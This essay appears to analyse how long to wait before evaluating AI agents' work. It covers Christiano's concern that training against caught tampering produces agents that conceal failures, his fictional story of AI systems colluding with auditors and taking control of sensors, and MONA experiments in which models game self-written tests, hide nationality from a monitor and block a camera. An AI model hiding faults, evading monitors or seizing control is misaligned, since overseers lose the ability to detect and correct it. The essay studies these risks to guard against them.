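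The company could end up with such an agent even without training on late failures. Suppose it tries 100 systems, of which 80 tamper carelessly, 15 are honest and 5 tamper only when they expect never to be caught. If it catches and discards the 80 careless ones, the share of careful tamperers rises from 5% to 25%, or 5 of the remaining 20.

Christiano's "wild guess" was a 40% chance that tampering with measurements becomes a significant problem if developers keep using roughly the same techniques. That figure excludes the further step to long-term planning. On that step, Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, says it is very unclear whether penalising a caught failure teaches the system to behave well or to avoid getting caught. He says clear experimental evidence will probably arrive before the problem becomes serious.

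The same talk makes the warning signs look less dependable, though. A system may not progress from small cover-ups to large ones. Once it can predict that people will check more closely after each trick, it has a reason to stop misbehaving, whether it is honest or is waiting for a chance to misbehave undetected. A fall in the number of incidents would not show which is the case.

### Machines that look good in hindsight

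Christiano had already imagined where this could lead in a 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. In the story, AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and people can no longer follow their decisions, so they judge the systems by results. At first, people can see the failures. For example, a financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist.

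These problems are easy to fix. When people discover a fraud, they heavily penalize the system that committed it, and when an auditor's figures are wrong, they train on the corrected ones. The systems learn to treat early results as a clue to the real goal, which includes having nothing look suspicious next year. People also add more cameras and audit the auditors. These steps are all sensible, and life gets better for a long time.

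But other AI systems build and run the cameras and the audits, and all of them have learned to prevent any problem from being reported. Eventually they take control of the sensors and the data centres, and the records show good results forever even though the people are dead or powerless.

Christiano doesn't present this story as a forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than Christiano expects. One of its main assumptions is that every system ends up with a goal that naturally extends its training, which Christiano considers among the least realistic parts of the story. The story is more useful for illustrating how a series of reasonable corrections could reward longer and longer planning, without anyone deciding to build a system with long-term goals.

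### The case for short-term AI

Barak and Edelman think people can get most of the benefits of AI from systems with only short-term goals. A short-term goal, in their sense, is to produce something people can evaluate on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before they build it. Software is harder to evaluate this way, as the kernel's 20-year-old bugs show.

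They argue that AI systems could take control from people only if systems with long-term goals were far more powerful than people assisted by short-term AI. They doubt that long-term systems would have such an advantage, because the world is hard to predict. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones over a few days, but the advantage shrinks as the forecast gets longer. Greater cognitive ability may likewise give only a limited advantage in running a company. In Swedish army entrance tests, the chief executives of large companies had an average cognitive score of 6.7, compared with 7.4 for doctors. Christiano finds this comparison unconvincing because boards also choose executives for their experience and for abilities that such tests don't measure well.

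Long-term goals would also be hard to train. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, only 0.6% of 100-step attempts avoid every dead end, so the system rarely earns a reward to learn from. Barak and Edelman therefore expect developers to train powerful systems on short-term objectives, and they see little reason for long-term goals to emerge from such training.

They give the example of an AI programmer that earns a reward whenever its code passes the tests for a task, and that also writes the tests for its own future tasks. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward for it, and collect easy rewards later. But if training scores each task separately, it doesn't teach the AI to give up reward now for more later. They point out that GPT-3 could have made its text easier to predict by repeating one word forever, after a few bad predictions at the start. It didn't, because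 its training scored each prediction separately, on text that people had written.

Training has changed since Barak and Edelman described reinforcement learning as having had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. *BLPO* (2026), which presents a method for training language-model agents on long tasks, cites a series of similar methods from 2025 and 2026. One long run can also beat several short ones. In *Infrathon* (2026), agents optimised AI infrastructure with a fixed amount of computing time, either in one run of 12 or 24 hours or in several shorter runs. GPT-6 Astra did better with one long run on all six tasks, but Claude Opus 5.5 did better with shorter runs on three of them. This is weak evidence against Barak and Edelman, because they were thinking of plans that take years and can't be scored when the run ends.

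Christiano agrees with much of the essay, including that AI will be strongest at short tasks and that deliberately keeping systems narrow could delay the danger considerably. But Barak and Edelman consider only developers who want a system to plan far ahead. In Christiano's argument, developers create a long-term planner by accident, while trying to stop a short-term system from tampering.

In the discussion that followed, Barak suggested having one system write code and another test it, each with a goal that people can measure, such as making a page load faster. Developers might also avoid training a system on how its own code performs in use. Christiano favoured trying this but was unsure how far it would work. He compared it to asking people who know nothing about software to settle arguments between senior Amazon engineers who care only about looking good that day. And if the company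 discovers a month later that the tester lied, and trains on that, the tester has a reason to think a month ahead. Christiano would accept a 75% chance that none of this becomes a problem, but found 99% hard to defend.

Another objection was that companies using the AI would deal with tampering because it would hurt them. Christiano agreed that it would do them some harm. But if tampering is common enough to reduce profits, it is also common enough for a company to train it away quickly, which is the fix that worries Christiano. A company that waits for a better solution might lose business to one that doesn't.

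### Late verdicts that stay out of training

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had earlier raised a different objection to Christiano's views. Deciding whether to keep using an agent takes far fewer evaluations than training it, so developers can spend much more on each one and look much further ahead. Ngo expects whole academic fields to study the effects of the most powerful systems. An agent gets no practice at fooling these later evaluations if developers never train it on them.

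Choosing whether to keep or replace an agent still selects for agents that look good, but only weakly. A company that chooses between two agents every three months makes eight choices in two years, while a training run can use many thousands of rewards. The difference matters because strong optimisation can turn small flaws in a measure into systematic exploitation, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains.

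Christiano gave three answers:

- The gap between the two kinds of feedback may be small. Collecting 10,000 past examples of one-year plans, for instance, seems realistic.
- Developers want agents that do well in the later evaluations, so they will look for training methods that achieve this. They could train a model to predict the later verdict and use its predictions as rewards.
- A system that has learned to look good over periods from a second to a month has already covered about six powers of ten. Two years is only about one more, so the habit might carry over without any training on two-year outcomes.

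The first answer seems right for code, since the company that merges 200 changes a day would have 10,000 thirty-day verdicts by day 80. The second answer describes the surrogates that trainers would like to have. Training on those surrogates would indirectly bring late verdicts into training, even if nobody used the verdicts themselves.

The third depends on what an agent learns from its rewards, and Ngo was more optimistic about this. During training, an agent sees people's instructions but may not see its reward. For most of that time it is also bad at fooling people. Ngo therefore thought the agent would more naturally learn to do what people ask than what they will rate highly. Christiano replied that models already seemed to respond to quirks in how people label their answers. Neither had an experiment that could settle the question.

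Ngo's distinction is useful even if this optimism is wrong, but relying on it protects a company only while the late verdicts stay out of training. Even then, the company could still choose an agent that is already good at concealment, as in the example of the 100 systems.

### Rewarding one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that separates the judge's foresight from the agent's. They want to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, by combining steps that wouldn't be worth taking separately.

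In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action at step *t* that leads to the highest total of present and future rewards:

*r*ₜ + γ·*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²·*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

With MONA, it learns to choose the action with the highest value of

*r*ₜ + *A*ₜ

Here *A*ₜ is the approval of an overseer, a person or model that estimates how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

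Suppose an agent writes the error monitoring for the billing system on Monday and adds the cache on Tuesday. In ordinary training, weak monitoring on Monday can raise the agent's reward on Tuesday, because nobody will see the cache's errors. With MONA, Monday's reward depends only on how useful the monitoring looks to the overseer. The agent can still do work that matters next month, but its reward for that work comes only from the overseer's judgement.

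Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its reward was high, but its code did badly on tests it hadn't written. Training with MONA led to a lower reward but better code.

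This is close to the AI programmer that Barak and Edelman imagined, except that the model didn't have to give up any reward to write poor tests. The result supports their claim that a system doesn't learn such a trick if training scores each step separately. Ordinary training taught the trick even though it covered only two steps.

In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject the applicant. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its tone. Given the same narrow gap between income and spending, it described a Welsh applicant as having a very low debt ratio but warned that an English applicant had very little money left over. With MONA,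 the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded it indirectly. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so it scores 0.95 if it delivers one box in 5 steps, but 1.80 if it blocks the camera first and delivers two boxes in 20 steps. An agent with a long enough planning horizon learned to block the camera, and the MONA agent didn't. In a version that used a neural network, the ordinary agent ended up cheating in 91.5% of games and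 the MONA agent in none.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained this way can't learn a plan whose value the overseer fails to see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. In Go, that is a loss because the rules define winning exactly. When the reward is imperfect, a plan that nobody understands may be brilliant, or it may exploit a mistake in the reward.

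MONA also doesn't prevent one-step tricks, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the answers that tests expect, and the agent still has a reason to impress the overseer. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) similarly says that process-based feedback in general may be harder to exploit than outcomes but can still teach a model to fool whoever is monitoring it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

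### When the overseer looks at the outcome

Approval that depends on outcomes can bring the cheating back. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with a test in which a frozen copy of the decision model read the rewritten application and made the decision. The result became the approval. The model in training soon learned to influence the frozen copy's decisions through the tone of the summaries it wrote, even though its own reward still covered only one step.

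Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing the approval, from safest to least safe:

| Where the approval comes from | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Rules out plans the overseer can't understand |
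| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | It may foresee that a trick will work without telling the overseer |
| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| The overseer waits for the real outcome | The same as ordinary training |

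Simulated outcomes therefore rank low, although they made Liang's shopping adviser much more honest. The adviser couldn't change a television's features, but in the loan test the agent's own summary was the input that produced the outcome. A simulation protects only if the agent's output can't distort the part that decides the reward. This is easier to ensure for product features than for code, because the code itself has to run in the simulation.

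MONA needs a good overseer, and follow-up work on building one is at an early stage. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the perfect overseer in that game with one trained to recognise intended and cheating behaviour. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with the perfect overseer. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The agent had barely learned to play, so its lack of cheating is weak evidence that a learned overseer is safe.

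### How far ahead, and for whom

In the billing example, a reviewer could ask on the 10th what the month-end job will do to the cache, and the agent would earn its reward that day for a change the reviewer understands. The company could instead wait until the 31st and reward the agent if no customer has complained. Both approaches consider effects three weeks ahead. The great advantage of waiting is that it will catch the fault even if no reviewer thought of month-end. But it also rewards anything else that keeps customers from complaining until the 31st.

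The company could use what it learns on the 31st without rewarding the agent for it. It could repair the cache, reconsider whether to keep the agent, and teach its reviewers to ask about month-end jobs. The reviewers would then look further ahead, but the agent would still receive its reward when it handed in the work. Some of the danger could return if the agent trained for long enough against reviewers who had learned only from the failures that people discovered.

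Barak and Edelman, Ngo, Christiano and the MONA team could all accept a judge who looks years ahead. They disagree about how far ahead an agent can safely be rewarded for planning, and whether companies will respect that limit when rewarding later outcomes produces better code.

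## How can a waiting time be chosen?

A company should keep waiting as long as it expects another day's evidence to be worth more than what it loses by waiting. The value of that evidence is the chance that it changes a decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. The company therefore has no reason to wait another day if nothing it could learn that day would change what it does.

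Take the earlier example of 1,000 merged changes, of which 100 are faulty, with half of the remaining hidden faults surfacing every 30 days. Suppose the company pays $500 a day to watch for trouble and keep the previous version ready, and saves $1,000 on each fault that surfaces while it does so. About 2.31 faults surface on the first day, so that day is worth $2,310. The value halves every 30 days and falls below $500 after

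30 × log₂(2,310 / 500) ≈ 66 days

Halving the daily cost would add 30 days to the waiting time, and so would doubling the number of faulty changes. A rough estimate of the fault rate is therefore enough to start with, because an error of a factor of two changes the waiting time by only 30 days.

Looking just one day ahead can end the wait too soon. The billing cache could not fail before month-end, so on the 11th another day of watching was worth nothing. Suppose watching that change costs $20 a day, and there is a 2% chance of a month-end fault that would cost $50,000 if nobody caught it in time. The 21 days to the 31st cost $420 and are worth $1,000. The company should therefore consider every later date, and keep waiting if any of them justifies the total cost of getting there. (Running the month-end job on a copy of the database would be cheaper still.)

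### The wait depends on the decision

When accepting work, the company would learn little by delaying the merge. It is better off merging once the checks are done, then choosing how long to keep the change easy to undo.

A trainer needs to know which way of working deserves more reward, and this takes less time than finding every fault. In the earlier example, careful work ranked above hasty work from about day 12. Its lead was 3 percentage points by day 30, nearly 8 by day 90 and 9 in the end. A trainer with many attempts to compare can stop soon after day 12, while one with few has to wait for the lead to grow. Slow feedback has drawbacks in training, and a longer window may also teach an agent to hide failures for longer, so the ease of adding days is not enough reason to extend the window.

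A company deciding whether to keep an agent can watch thousands of changes at once. The main harm from waiting is the extra faults that the worse agent produces.

### Paying people later

Employers have a similar problem with bonuses, because a banker's loans can look sound for years before they default. *Only time will tell* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2017) works out when an employer should pay in such cases. It mentions that the British regulator had begun to require banks to defer executives' bonuses for at least three years.

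In their basic model, a worker chooses once, at the start, between careful and careless work. The employer can't see the choice, but evidence about it arrives over time. The worker is more impatient than the employer, so late pay has to be larger to be worth the same to the worker.

For any record *h* of what has happened so far, the employer can compare how likely it is under each choice:

1 − L(*h* | careless) / L(*h* | careful)

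The result is 0 if both choices produce the record equally often, and 1 if careless work could never produce it. The informativeness of waiting until time *t*, written I(*t*), is the highest result for any record possible by then. It can't fall as time passes, because the employer can always ignore new evidence. Only the record with the highest result matters because the worker is risk-neutral, meaning they care about average pay and not how much it varies. The employer therefore gets the most incentive for its money by paying only for the record that is the strongest evidence of careful work.

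If the evidence consists of failures, the best record is no failure so far, and

I(*t*) = 1 − S(*t* | careless) / S(*t* | careful)

where S is the share of work that has not yet visibly failed. Imagine a human programmer with the failure rates from the earlier example, 2% for careful work and 15% for hasty work, and a half-life of 30 days. By day 30, 99% of the careful work and 92.5% of the hasty work has survived, so I(30) = 1 − 0.925/0.99 = 0.066. If working carefully costs the programmer $100 in effort, the bonus must be worth at least 100/0.066, or about $1,520 on average, to make it worthwhile. Waiting longer makes a smaller bonus sufficient, but the programmer's impatience adds to the employer's cost, here by 0.1% a day:

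| Payment date | Informativeness | Value to the programmer | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | 0.019 | $5,140 | $5,170 |
| Day 30 | 0.066 | $1,520 | $1,570 |
| Day 139 | 0.127 | $790 | $900 |
| Day 365 | 0.133 | $750 | $1,090 |

The best day to judge is day 139, when informativeness grows by 0.1% a day, the same rate as the penalty for waiting. This is the same stopping rule, expressed in percentages.

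One payment date is enough in this case. But if the programmer has a good offer elsewhere, the employer has to match it and can't save money by shrinking the bonus. The employer then needs only enough evidence, on average, to make careful work pay, and wants to get it with as little delay as possible.

A graph shows why two dates are then enough. Each possible date is a point, with its informativeness on the horizontal axis and its cost of delay on the vertical axis. The employer can reach any point on the line between two dates by splitting the pay between them. The cheapest combinations form the lower edge of the area the employer can reach. Every point on that edge is either a single date or lies on a line between two dates, so a third date can't lower the cost. Two dates help when evidence arrives in bursts, such as once in the first week of use and again at the end of the month.

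This result depends on the worker being risk-neutral. Hoffmann and colleagues also consider a cap on how fast the employer can pay, as a simple stand-in for risk aversion. The employer then spreads payments over more dates, and the worker needs a better record to earn the later ones.

Some of the theory's assumptions fit AI agents badly. A model in training has no living expenses, so the burden of delay falls on its trainers. The theory also assumes that the worker reads the contract before deciding how to work, whereas training changes an agent by rewarding what it has already done. Finally, the worker in the theory acts only once, at the start, so they can't hide a failure later. Someone who can act later, and who gets paid on day 139 if no failure is visible, has a reason to hide failures until then, which is Christiano's worry about rewarding later outcomes.

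The measure of informativeness is still useful because waiting helps only if careful and careless work will look different by the end of the wait. If both fail at the same rate during some period, an evaluator learns nothing then about whether the work was careful.

### Comparing two agents

Suppose a company wants to know which of two agents produces fewer faults, and 4.5% of one agent's merges and 2.6% of the other's need a fix within 30 days. Takerngsaksiri's team found these rates for agents and people, respectively. If half of the faults are visible by day 7, judging each merge then gives the company its verdicts sooner but misses the other half.

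The number of merges it needs from each agent is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fault rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two identical agents (the significance level). Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the power). For a 30-day window, n is 7.85 × 0.0683 / 0.019², or about 1,500. For a 7-day window, the rates are 2.25% and 1.3%, and n is 7.85 × 0.0348 / 0.0095², or about 3,000.

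The company has to collect these merges and then wait for the last one to complete its window:

| Merges a day per agent | 7-day window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 + 7 = 37 days | 15 + 30 = 45 days |
| 20 | 151 + 7 = 158 days | 74 + 30 = 104 days |

The short, 7-day window gives an answer first if each agent produces more than about 67 merges a day. But it will make an agent look better than it is if that agent's faults take longer to appear than the other agent's.

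At 20 merges a day, even the better window takes longer than the roughly three months between new models. The company can finish sooner by including merges it is still watching. The reliability of the comparison depends on the number of visible faults, and both windows in the table end with roughly 105 from the two agents combined. A survival comparison, which estimates the ratio of the agents' fault rates (the hazard ratio), can use every fault as soon as it appears. If half of the faults appear evenly over the first week and the rest evenly over the next 23 days, the company reaches 105 faults on day 26 at 100 merges a day, and on day 85 at 20 a day. This method works only if the hazard ratio stays roughly constant as merges age.

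The company may not need a difference that is significant at the 5% level. That threshold limits the risk of seeing a difference where there is none, but if the two agents are equally good and cost the same, choosing either one does no harm. At 20 merges a day, the company can expect about 17 faults from the worse agent and 10 from the better one by day 30. The worse agent will have shown more faults by then about nine times in ten, which is probably good enough for a choice that the company can reverse.

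A team that wants to keep its false positive rate at 5% should fix the date of the test in advance or use a stricter significance threshold each time it tests. If it tested every morning and stopped at the first significant result, it would report a difference between identical agents far more than 5% of the time.

### Using cases that are still open

Online advertisers have worked for years on predicting which clicks on an advert will lead to a purchase, called a conversion, when some buyers take weeks. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) reports that 58.7% of the conversions in one dataset came on the first day, with the rest spread over a long period. Waiting 30 days to judge each click leaves the advertiser's model out of date, but counting every click that has not yet led to a purchase as a failure makes its predictions too low.

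*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) jointly estimates the chance that a click ever converts and how long the conversion takes. A click that still hasn't converted well after the expected delay counts as a failure, while a recent click gives the model little information.

Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics, which works for faulty code if a surfacing fault takes the place of a purchase. Let *p* be the chance that a change is faulty and λ (lambda) the rate at which hidden faults surface. The chance that a change has shown no failure by age *a* is

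1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−λ*a*)

The first part, 1 − *p*, covers sound changes, and the rest covers faulty ones whose fault is still hidden. The chance that a change with no visible failure is faulty after all is therefore

*p*·e^(−λ*a*) / (1 − *p* + *p*·e^(−λ*a*))

For the 1,000 changes, this falls from 10% at hand-in to 1.4% on day 90, which matches the earlier count. The model can also produce a separate estimate for each change, whereas the Kaplan–Meier curve describes a whole group. For example, the estimate might start at 30% for a risky database change and 0.1% for a spelling correction.

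Fitting Chapelle's model is slow, so Safari and colleagues propose a faster method. They first treat every open case as final, which gives an estimate that is too low, and then correct it for the outcomes expected to appear later. In the earlier example of censoring, a company had merged 500 changes 90 days ago and 500 more 30 days ago, and had seen 69 failures, or 6.9%. By now, 87.5% of the faults in the older changes and 50% of those in the newer ones should have surfaced, an average of 68.75%. Dividing 6.9% by 0.6875 gives about 10%, the true share of faulty changes.

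The correction is accurate only if the assumed delays are. Chapelle's model assumes that practically no conversions come after a fixed window, which was 30 days in the data that Safari and colleagues used. The Linux kernel's faults have no such limit. Suppose again that 50 of the 100 faults have a half-life of 10 days and the other 50 have a half-life of 300 days. The company would see 47 faults by day 30 and 59 by day 90. A curve with a single half-life, fitted to those two points, levels off at 60, so the company would think it had found nearly every fault when 41 were still hidden.

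These models are safer for shorter forecasts, such as estimating the 90-day failure rate from 30 days of data, and only after some older changes have been followed for the full 90 days. The window can also differ by type of work. *Personalized Interpolation* (2025) notes that the right window for an advertiser depends on its product, and that game companies often wait longer between an installation and the action they care about. Similarly, a software company could watch a change to billing code until after the next month-end and a change to a help page for a few days.

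### Failures too rare to wait for

Some failures are so rare that a company may never see one while it waits. If each piece of work fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* pieces is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 merges without a serious failure, the company can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 merges without a serious failure.

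A company that merges 100 changes a day and gets a new model every 90 days sees 9,000 merges before the next model arrives. At best, it can show that the failure rate is below 1 in 3,000. If the agent destroys irreplaceable data once in 50,000 tasks, there is an 84% chance that the company sees no sign of it before the next model arrives.

A clean record also supports forecasts only over a period about as long as the record itself. If the company starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, then after *t* days without a failure, the chance of another *s* days without one is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 90 clean days, the chance of another 90 is 50%, and the chance of another 365 is about 20%.

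*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines this limit for systems that must almost never fail. Designers of life-critical systems have aimed for as few as one failure in a billion missions of an hour or more. By the rule of three, showing this for one-hour missions would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Looking back 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing, appeals to good engineering practice and other available methods often can't show that a system meets such a requirement before it is in use. Each method runs into limits as the requirement becomes stricter.

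The stopping rule gives a short wait for very rare failures, even disastrous ones, because another day of observation adds almost no information. After 9,000 clean merges, a further 100 lower the bound on the failure rate only from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 3,033. The company would do better to spend the money on limiting the damage, for instance by keeping backups the agent can't reach and requiring a person to approve deletions.

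### Releasing in stages

Large software companies release a change to a few users before they know for certain whether it works, watch for a set time, and then release it to more.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs its services in separate geographical areas called Regions. In an AWS article, the engineer Clare Liguori describes how AWS's software releases a change to these Regions in "waves". Each wave starts with a single machine or similar small unit, which typically handles at most 10% of the requests in its area. The first wave goes to a Region with little traffic, to limit the damage from a bad change. The second goes to a busy Region, where customers are likely to use all of the new code.

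AWS calls the period between stages "bake time", when the software keeps monitoring for problems that build slowly. A typical pipeline waits at least an hour after each single-machine stage, at least 12 hours after the first wave, and at least two to four hours after each later wave. The whole release takes four or five business days. If an alarm goes off, the software automatically restores the old version. Teams can shorten the wait for an urgent security fix, but AWS's most senior engineers must then scrutinise the change.

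AWS also requires a minimum amount of use, such as 100 requests to one function, so a night with few requests doesn't count as evidence of success. By the rule of three, 100 requests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, so the wait is long enough to detect common faults but far too short for rare ones.

Google's *Canarying Releases* describes releasing a new version to a small part of a service, called the canary, and comparing it with the rest, which still runs the old version. In its example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it receives, so if the canary gets 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Comparing the two versions at the same time is safer than comparing the service before and after a change, because other things may have changed in between.

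The pace of releases limits how long a canary can last. A team that releases every day can't watch each change for a week unless it runs several canaries at once, and Google advises against this because their effects can get mixed up. Google also recommends basing a canary's size and duration on how often past canaries failed, rather than on imagined worst cases.

A small first release reduces harm only if noticing the problem takes a fixed amount of time. If the company notices a fault only after ten users have hit it, ten users are harmed whatever the size of the release, and releasing to 5% of users means it takes 20 times as long to reach ten. With the billing cache, the delay was fixed because nothing could go wrong before the 31st. If only 5% of customers had been using the cache that day, about 20 invoices would have been wrong instead of 400. But a pipeline like AWS's would have released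 the change to everyone within about a week, so the company would have had to hold it at 5% until month-end.

Staged releases may become more important as agents write more code. Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that CloudKitchens, where they work, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases. They had not yet seen code quality fall, which they attribute to careful human inspection. But they expect companies to need automatic safeguards like canaries if AI writes a growing share of the code.

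### Verdicts that stay open

A provisional verdict lets the company act at once and correct the record later. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a similar method in online advertising, which records each click as a failure immediately and adds a second record, marked as a success, if the customer buys something later. For an agent's work, the company instead records a pass first and adds a failure if a fault surfaces.

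When the company is deciding whether to keep an agent, it can easily correct the record by recalculating the failure rate. In training, however, the agent has already learned from the first reward, and any later penalty would apply to a newer version of it.

A provisional verdict is more useful if it records what nobody has observed yet and when the company will check again. On the 10th, the company could have marked the billing cache as "passed, month-end not yet seen", released it to 5% of customers and set the next check for the 31st. Reviewing every change after a week would have missed the fault.

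The company also needs a date on which to close each verdict, because the longer it waits, the more sound changes it wrongly blames. In the example of 1,000 changes, each of the 900 sound ones had a 1 in 5,000 chance per day of being wrongly blamed, which averages 0.18 false accusations a day. After about day 110, real faults surface less often than this, so a newly blamed change is more likely to be sound than faulty. From then on, the company should investigate a blamed change before counting it as a failure.

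### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a waiting time for the much larger decision of when a new AI model may help to build its successor (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Under the possible American legislation he outlines, developers could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future leading models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds the next without people intervening or understanding the process.

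Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day delay itself after training each model that advances the state of the art. Its CEO, Amodei, said the delay could grow over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

Critics have mostly asked how much such a wait would slow AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60 to 90 day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Lifland calls these estimates highly uncertain. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

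Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher about the 14-day offer, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach dangerous capability. At 14 days each, the waits would total 12 weeks.

The wait could also give people time to find faults in the new model before it influences the next one. The stopping rule favors a long wait here, because a hidden fault could spread to later models and be very hard to undo. Each day of waiting also holds up less work than it might seem, since the proposed restriction covers only work on more capable models. If half of the model's remaining faults surfaced every 30 days, 28% would appear within 14 days, 75% within 60 and 87.5% within 90.

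Those figures apply to ordinary mistakes, and watching for 90 days would reveal little about very rare failures or about a model that behaves well because it expects people to be watching. Amodei would combine the wait with mandatory testing and outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees. The evaluators could search for such behaviour instead of waiting for it to appear. The proposed waiting period is set only in days, whereas AWS requires both a minimum time and a minimum amount of use. A similar requirement for new models, such as a set amount of completed testing, would prevent a developer from just waiting out the 60 days.
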